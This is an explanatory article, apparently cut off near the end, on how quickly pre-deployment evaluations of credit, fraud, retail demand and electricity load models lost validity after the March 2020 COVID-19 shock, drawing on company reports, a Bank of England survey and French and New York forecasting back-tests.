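# How quickly pre-deployment evaluations lose validity after a sudden distribution shift: evidence from credit, fraud and demand models in 2020

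## What a pre-deployment evaluation promises, and what changed in March 2020

A predictive model uses known facts to estimate something unknown. Supermarkets use such models to decide how much bread to order, payment companies to decide which card transactions to stop, and banks to decide whom to lend to and at what price. Before deploying a model, its builders test it on past cases whose outcomes they know. This test is the pre-deployment evaluation, and the people who rely on the model treat the score as evidence of how well the model will perform in use.

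In March 2020 governments responded to the COVID-19 pandemic with stay-at-home orders, and the behaviour that had produced years of data changed within days. *Data Science, Quarantined*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that draws on conversations with analytics directors, reports that models relied on past data and nothing in the recent past resembled the present. The episode is close to a natural experiment on how long an evaluation stays valid, because nobody chose the date to suit a particular model and the same shock hit grocers, card companies and lenders within the same few weeks.

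### Testing a model on the past

*A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for credit scoring. A bank gathers records of past applicants, with each attribute as it stood on the day of the original decision. It adds whether the applicant later defaulted, which usually means missing three payments in a twelve-month cycle. The modellers sort attributes such as income into bands and drop any attributes that barely predict default or that the law forbids. They then build a scorecard by fitting a logistic regression, a formula that converts the remaining attributes into a probability of default.

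Those records are the training data. A model can fit them too closely and pick up chance patterns that will not recur, so the builders keep some records back for testing. For a held-out test, they might set aside a random 30% of the loans from 2016 to 2018 and score the model only on those. These loans are new to the model but come from the same years as the training data. In an out-of-time test, which is harder, the builders train the model on loans from 2016 to 2018 and score it on loans from 2019. Lenders care about this because, as *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) explains, a default model is built from one fixed window of data and then stays in use, with little change, for a long time. Modellers expect a somewhat lower score on the later period, and the size of the drop gives them a rough idea of how quickly the model's performance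 declines.

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, lists both tests among the normal activities of model development and generally places validation before a model's first use. It replaced the 2011 guidance that was in force when the pandemic began, and it does not cover generative or agentic AI.

A model's test score reliably predicts its performance in use only if the test cases and the new cases come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this the assumption that cases are independent and identically distributed, or "iid". Let P be the distribution of the test cases, meaning how often each combination of inputs x and outcome y occurs, and let Q be the distribution of the cases the model meets in use. The test score is an average over a sample from P. With 10,000 held-out cases and an error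 rate of 10%, chance leaves an uncertainty of about 0.6 percentage points either way, and a bigger sample shrinks it further. But more data from P can't show whether Q is the same as P. That would take data from Q, which isn't available before release. An out-of-time test helps a little because it exposes the model to a real change between two periods, but only to a change as large as the one that occurred between them.

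### How inputs and outcomes come apart

Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. It takes several forms because the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes has two factors that can change separately: P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the chance of an outcome given the inputs.

Suppose a grocer forecasts pasta sales from the number of shoppers, and every 100 shoppers buy 20 packs. On a normal day 1,000 people come and the shop sells 200 packs. Then offices close, people eat at home, and 1,800 come. If every 100 shoppers still buy 20 packs, the shop sells 360. This is called covariate shift: the inputs have changed, but their relation to sales has not. A model that learned the right relation still forecasts well, but one trained only on days with up to 1,200 shoppers may not, because it has to extrapolate beyond its examples.

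Suppose a cardholder who has never bought online before places a €400 electronics order late at night, and that 5 in 100 such orders used to be fraudulent. When the shops close, honest customers start placing this kind of order too, and the share of fraud falls to 1 in 100. The probability of fraud given the same input, P(y | x), has changed, which is concept drift in the narrow sense. The model still assigns a 5% risk and stops customers it should let through. Terminology varies. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution and call the narrow case "real drift".

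Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 borrowers, 30 will default. When they applied, 12 of those 30 had nearly exhausted their credit cards, as had 97 of the 970 who will repay. An applicant with nearly exhausted cards therefore has a 12 in 109 chance of default, or 11%. If the default rate doubles but defaulters and repayers each look the same as before, 24 of 60 defaulters and 94 of 940 repayers have nearly exhausted cards, and the same application carries a risk of 24 in 118, or 20%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a medical example. A pneumonia model trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease classifies 5% of patients as positive in January. The true share is probably higher, because the model was trained on data with the old rate.

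As the loan example shows, label shift also changes P(y | x), so on individual applications it can look just like concept drift. If only the base rate has moved, the lender can correct every prediction with a single adjustment for the new rate, but if the relation between x and y has itself changed, the lender needs fresh outcomes to learn the new one.

Real distribution shifts usually combine several kinds of change. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a fall in performance into three parts: familiar but difficult cases become more frequent, outcomes change for familiar cases, and cases appear that the training data rarely or never contained. In their running example, a model learns to predict employment from people in West Virginia and is then used in Maryland. If Maryland has more people whose employment is hard to predict,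 reweighting the old records may be enough. If people with the same demographics have different chances of a job there, new data may be necessary. Their method compares the relation between inputs and outcomes only over inputs that both places share. March 2020 produced many inputs with no precedent, for which the old data contain no relation to compare with and so can't show whether it changed.

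### Sudden shifts and ordinary ageing

Models also lose accuracy in years without a sudden shock. Khan and Sadaoui describe fraudsters who gradually move from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots, and they cite consumer behaviour in the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of sudden change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift's width as the distance between its starting point and end point. An abrupt drift has a width of zero, while in a gradual drift the old and new patterns coexist for a while and the new one accounts for a growing share of cases.

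Gradual ageing is manageable because old and new patterns coexist. While old-style cases keep arriving, the model stays partly right, and examples of the new pattern accumulate for training the next version. A lender that has watched a scorecard lose a little accuracy each year can also extrapolate that trend and plan a replacement. After an abrupt shift, the trend is useless for prediction, and on the first day there are no new examples to retrain on. Fraud teams need to know which kind of change they face. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls for methods that distinguish fraudsters' slow adaptation from sudden, natural drift, such as drift caused by a change to the sales platform.

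The 2020 shift took days in some places and a few weeks in others. That is effectively instantaneous for a scorecard that a bank rebuilds every few years, but an operator that updates its electricity forecast every day has time to collect a good deal of new data during a two-week transition.

### What the scores measure

Fraud and credit models rank cases by risk, and AUC measures the quality of the ranking. *ROC and AUC*, part of Google's machine learning course, defines it as the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, two borrowers who default and three who repay form six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. If the model gives the defaulter the higher risk in five of the six pairs, its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Gini rescales AUC as 2 × AUC − 1, so this model has a Gini of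 0.67 and random guessing has 0.

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so doubling every predicted probability leaves it unchanged. In the loan example above, where defaults doubled but defaulters looked the same as before, AUC would not change, even though the bank's losses would be twice the forecast.

Precision and recall measure how well a model picks out cases to act on, such as payments to flag as fraud. Suppose 40 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and the model flags 60, of which 30 are fraudulent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 30 of 60 or 50%. Recall is the share of fraud that the model catches, 30 of 40 or 75%. Accuracy is of little use here, because a model that flags nothing is right 99.6% of the time. Precision depends on how common fraud is. If fraud halves and nothing else changes, the model catches 15 of 20 cases and raises the same 30 false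 alarms, so recall stays at 75% but precision drops to 33%.

The usual measure of error in forecasts of quantities is MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error. If a shop sells 100, 200 and 50 loaves on three days and the forecasts were 110, 180 and 60, the errors are 10%, 10% and 20% of actual sales, and MAPE is 13.3%. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* notes that most textbooks recommend MAPE, then discusses its weaknesses, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) criticizes papers at leading AI conferences for applying it to unsuitable data. One weakness is that MAPE divides by the actual value, so a forecast of 100 is 50% off when sales double to 200 but 100% off when they halve to 50. If sales fall to 2, the error is 4,900%, and if they fall to zero, it is undefined. The MAPEs of a business whose demand collapsed in 2020 and one whose demand surged are therefore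 not directly comparable, even if both forecasters misjudged the change by the same factor.

### Waiting for the outcome

Nobody can calculate these scores until the true outcomes are known. The wait between a prediction and its outcome, called the label delay, differs greatly between demand, fraud and credit.

For demand it is short. The outcome of a forecast arrives when the forecast period ends, which for tomorrow's bread or the next hour's electricity means hours or days. (Even this has a catch. A shop that runs out of flour records what it sold and not what customers wanted.)

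How long it takes to learn that a payment was fraudulent depends on who reports it. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured the time from the first fraud on a card to the moment the card company blocked it. About 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. These figures mainly describe fraud that investigators find. Cardholders report some frauds weeks later, when they notice a charge they never made. Online merchants may wait longer still, because they learn of fraud through chargebacks, the reversal of payments after a dispute. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) puts that wait at up to several weeks or months. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026)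 uses a range of 30 to 180 days for fraud labels generally. The estimates conflict less than they seem to, since an investigator's block and a settled dispute are different events. The gap means that a model's precision can be measured before its recall, because investigators check flagged payments within days, while the frauds it missed are discovered only as customers complain.

Predictions about loans take the longest to check. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a business that accepts 100 customers with an average default probability of 5% over the next twelve months. If the scorecard is accurate, about five will default, but the business must wait twelve months to count them. A lender that follows each customer in a full year's intake for a year must wait two years from the first loan. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* gives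 a wait of 12 to 36 months, the time its loans take to mature. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait a blind period, in which a firm has only indirect evidence about its model.

Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If neither the delay nor the selection of observed outcomes depends on the model or on the outcome itself, a running score is merely out of date. If the model's decisions determine which outcomes are observed, the score is also biased, and waiting for more outcomes does not remove the bias.

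### Three intervals and a starting date

Label delay is one reason to distinguish three intervals that accounts of model failure tend to conflate. All three begin when the shift starts. Time to loss ends when performance falls materially, time to detection when someone discovers the fall, and time to recovery when the model is repaired. Suppose a shift begins on 10 March, a grocer's forecast error passes twice its tested level on 12 March, the planners notice on 16 March, and a corrected model goes live on 6 April. Time to loss is two days, time to detection is six and time to recovery is 27. For 25 days, the grocer ordered stock using a model that no longer performed as it had in testing.

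A lender could have the same two-day time to loss and find out a year later. Detection from outcomes can never be quicker than the label delay, so anything faster has to come from the inputs or the model's own scores, by way of statistical tests for a shift. Time to loss is easier to establish in retrospect. Researchers take a frozen model, one that nobody has retrained or corrected since its evaluation, and run it over the period in question in a back-test. The result still depends on what counts as a "material" fall, and on the date chosen as the start. For spring 2020 the main dates are these:

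- **9 March.** Italy's prime minister signs a decree that extends the existing regional restrictions to the whole country. The Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Decreto del Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri 9 marzo 2020* (2020) gives 10 March as the day it takes effect.
- **15 March.** Puerto Rico issues the first stay-at-home order by a US state or territory.
- **17 March.** France's lockdown begins at noon and lasts until 11 May. CESE's *Covid-19 : les mesures prises pour lutter contre la propagation du virus* (2020), a notice from the country's economic and social council, lists the few permitted reasons for leaving home.
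- **19 March.** California issues the first order by a US state.
- **27 March.** The US president signs the CARES Act, a relief law. The Congressional Research Service's *Mortgage Provisions in the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act* describes its section 4022, which provides forbearance, an agreed pause in payments, on federally backed mortgages. Section 4021, which NCLC's *Sec. 4021. Credit Protection During COVID–19* reproduces, changes how lenders report such agreements to credit bureaus, with a covered period that reaches back to 31 January; many paused loans had to appear as current.

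The CARES Act came eighteen days after the Italian decree, less than one monthly billing cycle later. But the legal dates only approximate when behaviour changed. According to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, a summary of a magazine article, COVID-19 products filled the top ten Amazon searches in several countries in less than a week at the end of February, before any of the national orders. Italy peaked first, then Spain, France, Canada and the United States.

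Phone-location data support this. *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders*, by Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues, counted 42 US states and territories with mandatory orders between 1 March and 31 May, covering 73% of counties. In 97.6% of the counties with data, people moved around less in the 28 days after an order than in the 28 days before it. But in the two weeks after California's order, movement also fell in counties that had no order of their own. The paper lists other possible causes, including emergency declarations, school closures and news coverage. The date of a local order is therefore a poor guide to when an American model's data changed.

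## What companies and banks reported in 2020

The first evidence that models had failed came from the companies running them. Between May and September 2020, engineers and executives described the failures to reporters, a few wrote their own accounts, and a consulting firm and a central bank sent out questionnaires. These accounts concern systems in real use, but the firms chose what to disclose, and most gave either no figures or figures they did not define. Only a grocery delivery service and an airline have a published score from both before and after the shock.

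### Instacart's shelf predictions

The American company Instacart sends paid shoppers into supermarkets to fill online orders. It does not own the stock, so a model estimates the probability that each product is on the shelf in each store, for hundreds of millions of product and store combinations. When the probability is low, the app suggests that the customer pick a replacement. The training data come from the shoppers, who mark each item as found or not found, so the true outcome is known as soon as a shopper reaches the shelf.

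Instacart's estimates began to go wrong in mid-March. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reported that the company's measure of item availability fell from 93% to 61%, which alerted its engineers. Sharath Rao, Instacart's machine learning director, called it "a shock to the system". Customers who used to buy toilet paper occasionally were emptying the shelves of toilet paper, wipes, hand sanitizer, eggs and cheese. Products that shoppers had found on every visit in February were now quite likely to be out of stock.

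The engineers cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days, which Rao described as a trade-off between volume and freshness. Ten days into the panic buying, for example, a six-week window would still include 32 days of data from before it began. A ten-day window would exclude those days, but it would hold less than a quarter of the observations, and many products sell too rarely to show up in it.

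The team also began scoring the items every hour instead of every three hours. Scoring means running the existing model on the latest observations, so it refreshes the inputs without changing what the model has learned. Instacart wrote that it had doubled the rate, although this change would triple it, so it may have reached hourly scoring in stages. The gain was limited because observations took several hours to travel from the store to the old system, as Instacart said in a later engineering post. Finally, the team retuned the model's hyperparameters, which are the settings engineers choose before training.

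By 9 June the measure stood at about 85%. Instacart had recovered three quarters of the loss in twelve weeks, but the measure was still 15 points short of 100%, about twice the 7-point gap before the pandemic. Shopping had also shifted again in the week before Vanian's article, when protests over the death of George Floyd affected which stores were open and how well stocked they were.

It is unclear what these percentages measure, because Vanian described the metric in one place as evaluating how many items are found at a store, and in another as evaluating the model's predictions. It could be the found rate, which is the share of ordered items that shoppers find, or the share of predictions that were right. A fall in the share of correct predictions would be much more direct evidence against the model, because a fall in the found rate reflects empty shelves as well as bad predictions. For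 example, if customers order 1,000 items, the model gives each a 61% chance of being found, and shoppers find 610, then the found rate is only 61% even though the model's probabilities were right on average.

The recovery is ambiguous for the same reason. Instacart explained in 2023 that it hides items whose model score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the selection and increases the found rate. The company adjusts thresholds in a crisis because its models need many observations before they adapt, while thresholds can be changed without retraining. If the published metric was the found rate, and if the team was already adjusting thresholds in spring 2020, part of the rise from 61% to 85% may have come from hiding scarce items such as toilet paper rather than from better predictions.

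The share of orders in which shoppers found every item, a stricter measure, took far longer to recover. Prescott wrote in *Instacart's Item Availability Architecture*, the last post in the 2023 series, that the company had returned order quality to pre-pandemic levels "in the last couple of years". The accompanying chart shows the share of complete orders, without absolute figures. This share is very sensitive to the found rate for single items. If availability were independent across items, a ten-item order would be complete 48% of the time at a found rate of 93%, 20% at 85%, and less than 1% at 61%.

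### How much of the past to keep

Instacart later replaced its emergency ten-day window with a model that combines an item's typical availability over 7 to 180 days with its trend over the past half day to 30 days. For items with recent observations, the model also uses the latest report from the store. Google made a milder change to its traffic forecasts after worldwide traffic fell by up to half. Lau (2020) wrote in *Google Maps 101* that the models now prioritized patterns from the previous two to four weeks over older ones.

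DoorDash, a restaurant delivery company, forecasts orders for each region and half-hour so that enough drivers are available. Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*, reported that the old model severely underpredicted demand once restrictions began, then partly recovered without retraining. Its inputs included demand on recent days, so its forecasts could rise with the orders. When the team built a replacement, giving less weight to pre-pandemic data either made no difference or did harm, while extending the training data from eight weeks to a full year helped significantly. Instacart had found the opposite, and timing probably explains some of the disagreement. By the summer, a year of DoorDash's data included months of pandemic orders, whereas in late March Instacart had only days of them.

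In a three-week comparison, the new DoorDash model stayed within the company's target range 95% of the time and the old one 67%. The 28-point gap does not measure the damage done by the pandemic, because Cai gave no figure for the old model before March and the new one had improvements that would have helped in any year, such as treating the day of the week as a category.

### An airline model that fell to chance

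In *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19*, Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021) studied a model that helped an international airline price the optional extras it sells on top of a ticket. The model uses a booking request to predict how likely the customer is to buy. They reported that its performance dropped from 75% during training to 50% during testing. Their chart caption identifies the measure as AUC, so 50% means the model was no better than chance at telling likely buyers from unlikely ones.

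The developers trained the model on data from March to December 2019 and evaluated it with K-fold cross-validation, which splits the records into K parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. All the parts came from the same ten months, so this was a held-out test, not an out-of-time one. The chart of the model's performance in use starts in January 2020. Some of the drop could be seasonal, since the training data included no January or February, but seasonality alone seems unlikely to reduce a model's performance to chance.

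One input, the number of days between the booking request and the flight, changed because customers could not be sure of travelling and stopped booking far ahead. They also travelled alone more often and bought more one-way tickets, and the airline flew shorter routes.

A change in booking dates can worsen a model's ranking of customers in two ways. Suppose families who book months ahead usually pay to sit together and last-minute travellers rarely pay for anything, so the model can separate buyers from non-buyers by booking date. In a covariate shift, the families might stay at home, leaving almost only people who book in the final week. Booking date would then no longer separate buyers from non-buyers, and AUC would fall towards 0.5 even though last-minute travellers behaved as before. In concept drift, the families might still travel and pay but book in the final week, making late bookers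 more likely to pay than before. Garg and colleagues found signs of both in the airline's data, but did not work out how much of the fall in AUC each one caused.

The metric makes this a cleaner case than Instacart's, but it is still a single model at an unnamed airline. The paper calls it "one of the deployed models" and doesn't report how the others did. Deepair, which employs one of the authors, paid for the research. The paper goes on to propose a pricing system with a built-in shift detector, so this model may have been chosen as the opening example because its performance dropped so much.

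### Retail and recommendation models in the press

Most press accounts contain no performance figures. *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models* (Heaven, 2020), the article behind the Benton Institute's summary of Amazon searches, collected several of the best-known examples. Bulk orders disrupted the automated inventory system of a company that supplies sauces and condiments to Indian retailers. A large streaming service had trouble with its recommendations after a rush of new subscribers. Both examples came from Rajeev Sharma of Pactera Edge, a consultancy that advises companies on such problems and described automation as "in tailspin". The founder of Featurespace, which sells fraud detection, told Heaven that its models were not badly affected. Both men may well have been right, but each described the market in a way that suited his business.

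The number of articles overstates the number of cases because The Batch, an AI newsletter, and various blogs retold the condiment story and others from the same reporting.

Some problems that reporters attributed to algorithms had other causes. Gizmodo reported that Amazon, whose logistics run largely on automated predictions, ran short of toilet paper and bottled water, and that its one- and two-day deliveries were delayed by several days. Even a perfect forecast on 15 March would not have increased the warehouses' stock of toilet paper that week.

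At the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, algorithms suggest garments to human stylists, who decide what to send. In one quarter of 2020, its sales of leggings, yoga pants and similar clothes rose by 350%. Pressman (2020) reported in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* that the stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes themselves because the algorithms had fallen behind. Customers may have noticed little, in which case a measure of their satisfaction would have hidden the algorithms' failure. Pressman also reported that Facebook's translation systems encountered pandemic vocabulary they had never been trained on.

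Phrasee, a London company that generates marketing copy, had a different problem. Heaven reported that the company banned phrases such as "going viral" and "party wear". Its system could still write the same sentences as in February, but people's standards for acceptable copy had changed, so a test based on February's standards would not have detected the problem.

### The Bank of England's survey

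Unlike case reports, a survey can count the firms that noticed no problem. In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks and insurers how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning and data science. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports answers from 26 banks, 17 British and nine foreign, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. It leaves out six insurers because they were too few to represent their sector.

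About 35% of the banks (nine of the 26) reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi (2021) added in a later version of the article, *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning*, that just 8% (two banks) reported an improvement. The other 15 or so reported neither.

Despite these problems, half of the banks said that machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said they had become less important. About 35% were more willing to take risks on machine learning projects, the same share that reported harm to their models. A smaller share, 23%, raised funding for planned applications, while 11.5% cut it.

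The Bank acknowledged that the survey can't show how large the harm was. "Model performance" was one entry in a list of issues that existing applications might have encountered, and banks could report only a small or large effect in either direction. They were not asked which models had got worse, by what metric, or from what date. A bank with one slightly worse marketing model and a bank with a broken fraud system could both appear among the nine. Each bank also counts once regardless of size, so 35% is not the share of assets held by the affected banks.

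The survey's timing is also a problem for credit models. In August, a lender had at most five months of pandemic repayment data, but these models typically predict default over twelve months, and many borrowers had been allowed to pause their payments. A bank that reported no harm to its credit models may not yet have had enough data to tell.

The survey also does not show that machine learning models were especially fragile, because the questionnaire did not ask about traditional models and so gives no rate for comparison. Bholat and colleagues thought the likely cause of the problems was the sudden movement in economic conditions, including unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which forced banks to recalibrate traditional models too. In Bruegel's *The impact of COVID-19 on artificial intelligence in banking* (2021), Bholat and a colleague again said that the crisis had affected both kinds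 of model.

The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), a short summary of the survey results, nevertheless concluded that the change in performance called for more continuous monitoring and validation, rather than static validation and testing. This advice is sensible, but the survey is weak evidence for it because it did not compare banks that validated continuously with banks that tested once.

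### Which failures became public

Companies mostly reported these problems once they had a fix to describe, since a company whose model was still broken had little reason to publicize it. Vanian's headline was about how Instacart fixed its AI, and Cai's post introduced a better model. Both companies also used their engineering posts to recruit, listing or linking to job openings at the end. Lau wrote in September that Google Maps' arrival times had been accurate for over 97% of trips, but gave no separate figure for the weeks when traffic halved.

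Published cases probably overstate the typical loss, because a drop to 61% is more likely to be reported than a drop to 90%. They probably also overstate how quickly and how often models recovered, because they leave out the models that nobody repaired.

Some firms did not know that their models had failed. Chitlur (2021), in *Maintaining Machine Learning Model Accuracy Through Monitoring*, acknowledged that DoorDash had previously taken a long time to discover outdated models because it had no way to monitor for them. Chitlur did not date those incidents, but a company with outdated models and no monitoring in April 2020 could have told a survey in good faith that its models were fine.

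McKinsey's *Global survey* (2020) covered 2,395 people in June 2020, of whom 1,151 worked at organisations that used AI. Respondents whose companies had adopted more AI were more likely to report that models had performed poorly during the pandemic. At the companies that earned the most from AI, 32% of respondents reported poor performance in marketing and sales, 21% in product development and 19% in service operations.

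This is partly because firms with more models have more chances to see one fail. If each model independently has a 5% chance of failing visibly, a firm with three models has a 14% chance of seeing at least one failure, and a firm with 30 has a 79% chance. But in the same survey, 53% of the high earners said they tracked model performance, compared with 29% of the rest, so we can't tell from McKinsey's figures whether the high earners had more failures or noticed more of them.

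Banks had reasons to slant their answers to the Bank of England's voluntary questionnaire. It came through their supervisors, and a bank may hesitate to tell its supervisor that a model has failed. But banks could also blame the pandemic for models that were already weak, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

Despite these biases, one airline's case is enough to show that a carefully tested model can lose all its ranking power in use. Estimating how often that happened, or how much a typical model lost, would require a set of models chosen before anyone knew how they had performed.

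## Day-by-day tests of electricity demand forecasts

Electricity forecasts can show the day on which a model began to fail, unlike most of the companies' accounts, which don't include a series of errors. Meters record a country's consumption, known as its load, as it happens, so the label delay is about a day. Grid operators in Europe and the United States publish the figures, so anyone can run a back-test on them. France's lockdown also began at an exact time, noon on 17 March. Unlike a lender's decision, a forecast doesn't affect which outcomes become known.

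Accuracy matters because grids can store little electricity, so producers plan ahead which power stations to run. If the forecast is too high, they pay for capacity that nobody needs. If it is too low, they have to find extra capacity at short notice.

### A French model trained to August 2019

The most detailed of these tests is in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020). The three researchers, who work for EDF, France's main electricity provider, trained a model on half-hourly French load from January 2012 to August 2019. They tested it on three later periods: 1 September 2019 to 15 March 2020, 16 March to 15 April, and 16 April to 7 June. The second period starts a day before the lockdown because consumption had already changed by then.

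The model is a generalized additive model, the type EDF uses as its main forecasting tool. It adds up separate contributions:

load = level for the day of the week + effect of temperature + effect of the time of year + a multiple of yesterday's load + a multiple of last week's load + error

The temperature and time-of-year effects are smooth curves estimated from the training data. Each half-hour of the day has its own model, so the forecast for 8 pm uses the load at 8 pm one day and one week earlier.

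The frozen model's MAPE was 1.39% before the lockdown, 4.83% in the first month of lockdown and 3.12% in the following seven weeks. Its root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large misses more weight, was 1,085 MW before the lockdown, 3,005 MW on 16 and 17 March, and 2,961 MW over the whole first month. The first two days were already as bad as the month as a whole, so time to loss was two days at most.

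Only the French model's coefficients were frozen. Like DoorDash's old model, it took recent demand as an input, so its forecasts fell as consumption fell. A model that used only the calendar and weather would probably have done worse. The French model still kept overestimating demand because it had learned how demand usually changes from one day to the next. On Mondays it added the usual jump from Sunday, but with offices shut, demand hardly rose. This is concept drift, since the same Sunday load and Monday temperature now implied a lower Monday load.

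France lifted its restrictions on 11 May, so more than half of the third period falls after the lockdown, when demand was moving back towards the pattern in the training data. The improvement to 3.12% therefore does not mean that the old model had begun to fit lockdown demand.

### Four ways of correcting the model

Obst and colleagues then tried to repair the model using only the data available by each day of the test. Like Instacart's engineers, they had little new data, but their shortage was more severe because each half-hourly model had only ten new observations after ten days of lockdown.

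**A Kalman filter with a break.** This method keeps the old curves and multiplies each contribution by a number that can change every day. Each half-hourly model has ten such multipliers. When the day's load is known, the filter corrects them:

new multiplier = old multiplier + gain × forecast error

The gain depends on how uncertain the multipliers are compared with ordinary day-to-day noise. In the simplest case, there is a single multiplier on an input that always equals 1. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the multiplier has a variance of P, the gain is P / (P + 1). After years of stable data P is small, say 0.01, and the gain is 1%, so a forecast that is 3,000 MW too high lowers the next one by only 30 MW. At the start of the lockdown the researchers add 1 to P, which raises the gain to 50%, and the same error lowers the next forecast by 1,500 MW. As new data arrive P shrinks again,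 and the gain drops to about a third on the second day and a quarter on the third, so the multipliers change quickly for a few days and then become steady.

**Fine-tuning** adjusts the coefficients of the model itself, starting from their old values and moving them in small steps that each reduce the squared error on the lockdown days so far. It stops after 50 to 100 steps because the model has far more coefficients than there are new observations. A complete refit could reproduce ten days perfectly and still forecast the eleventh badly, while a short adjustment stays close to what the model learned from seven years of data. Only the coefficients on yesterday's and last week's load changed noticeably. Monday's fell most, which removed the jump that no longer happened, and Saturday's rose because Fridays had become much quieter.

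Neither method can help on the first day of the French lockdown, when there are no French lockdown data. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so the researchers built a similar model for Italy, fine-tuned it on Italian data from 28 February onwards, and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They scaled these changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French model's coefficients.

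The last method combined twelve forecasts, weighting each by how much it had recently helped. One of the twelve treated every day as a Saturday, because the daily pattern of weekday consumption in lockdown had come to resemble a Saturday's.

The table gives the MAPE of the main versions. A dash marks methods that exist only once a lockdown has begun.

| Version | 1 Sept – 15 March | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
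|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuned | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Italian correction | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Italian correction, then fine-tuned on French data | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Every day a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

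The Italian correction was the most accurate method at first. On 16 and 17 March its RMSE was 1,984 MW, a third less than the frozen model's 3,005 MW and also below the 2,674 MW of the Kalman filter with a break. But the method kept adjusting French forecasts to follow Italian consumption, which recovered faster than French consumption in the second month. Its error in that month was 6.09%, almost twice that of the uncorrected model. Fine-tuning on French data removed the problem.

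The Saturday forecast was worse than the frozen model in every period, yet adding it to the mix reduced the first month's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because it was too low while the other forecasts were mostly too high. For example, if one forecast is 2,000 MW too high and another is 4,000 MW too low, a mix with two thirds of the weight on the first is exactly right. In the third period, when the other forecasts had lost most of their bias, the mix had a slightly lower error without the Saturday forecast (1.44%) than with it (1.49%).

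Recovery was quick but incomplete. Even the best version's error was twice its pre-lockdown level in the first month and still about a sixth above that level over the next seven weeks.

### Hindsight in the French results

These figures somewhat overstate how well the repairs performed, mainly because the researchers gave the filter the date of the break. One version of the filter, which assumes that the multipliers never change, had a first-month error of 2.79% with the date and 4.81% without it, practically the same as the frozen model's. The version in the table, which allows for a little change every day, depended less on the date. By the third period, it was nearly as accurate without the date as with it.

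This help is fairly realistic for a national lockdown, since everyone at EDF knew about the lockdown from the news, although choosing 16 March over 17 March involved looking at the data. The help would be much less realistic for an unannounced shift.

The methods also benefited from hindsight to different degrees. The researchers set the filter's ordinary rate of change using data from before September 2019, as an operator could have done. But they added the Saturday forecast after seeing lockdown consumption, and they chose the number of fine-tuning steps partly because values in that range often work well in practice. They also tested a dozen methods on the same twelve weeks, so the best one will look better on those weeks than it would in the next crisis.

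The third advantage is knowing the weather. A real forecast of tomorrow's load relies on a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, but Obst and colleagues used the temperatures that meteorologists later observed, to keep the data open and the comparison between methods clean. This makes all the errors too small and exaggerates the relative damage of the lockdown. If weather forecasts added an independent error of 800 MW in every period, the frozen model's RMSE would rise from 1,348 to 3,067 MW, a factor of 2.3, compared with 2.7 in the published figures.

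According to the paper, experts had to correct the model's forecasts during those weeks, so EDF did not simply accept errors of 5%. The paper doesn't report how accurate the corrected forecasts were.

### New York, state and city

Forecasts also lost accuracy in American back-tests. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, trained three types of neural network on New York State load and weather data from 2017 up to the stay-at-home order of 22 March 2020. The networks forecast load a day ahead for each of the next ten weeks. Their errors rose from 2.97% to 4.48%, from 3.22% to 5.32% and from 2.78% to 4.85% between normal conditions and the period after the order.

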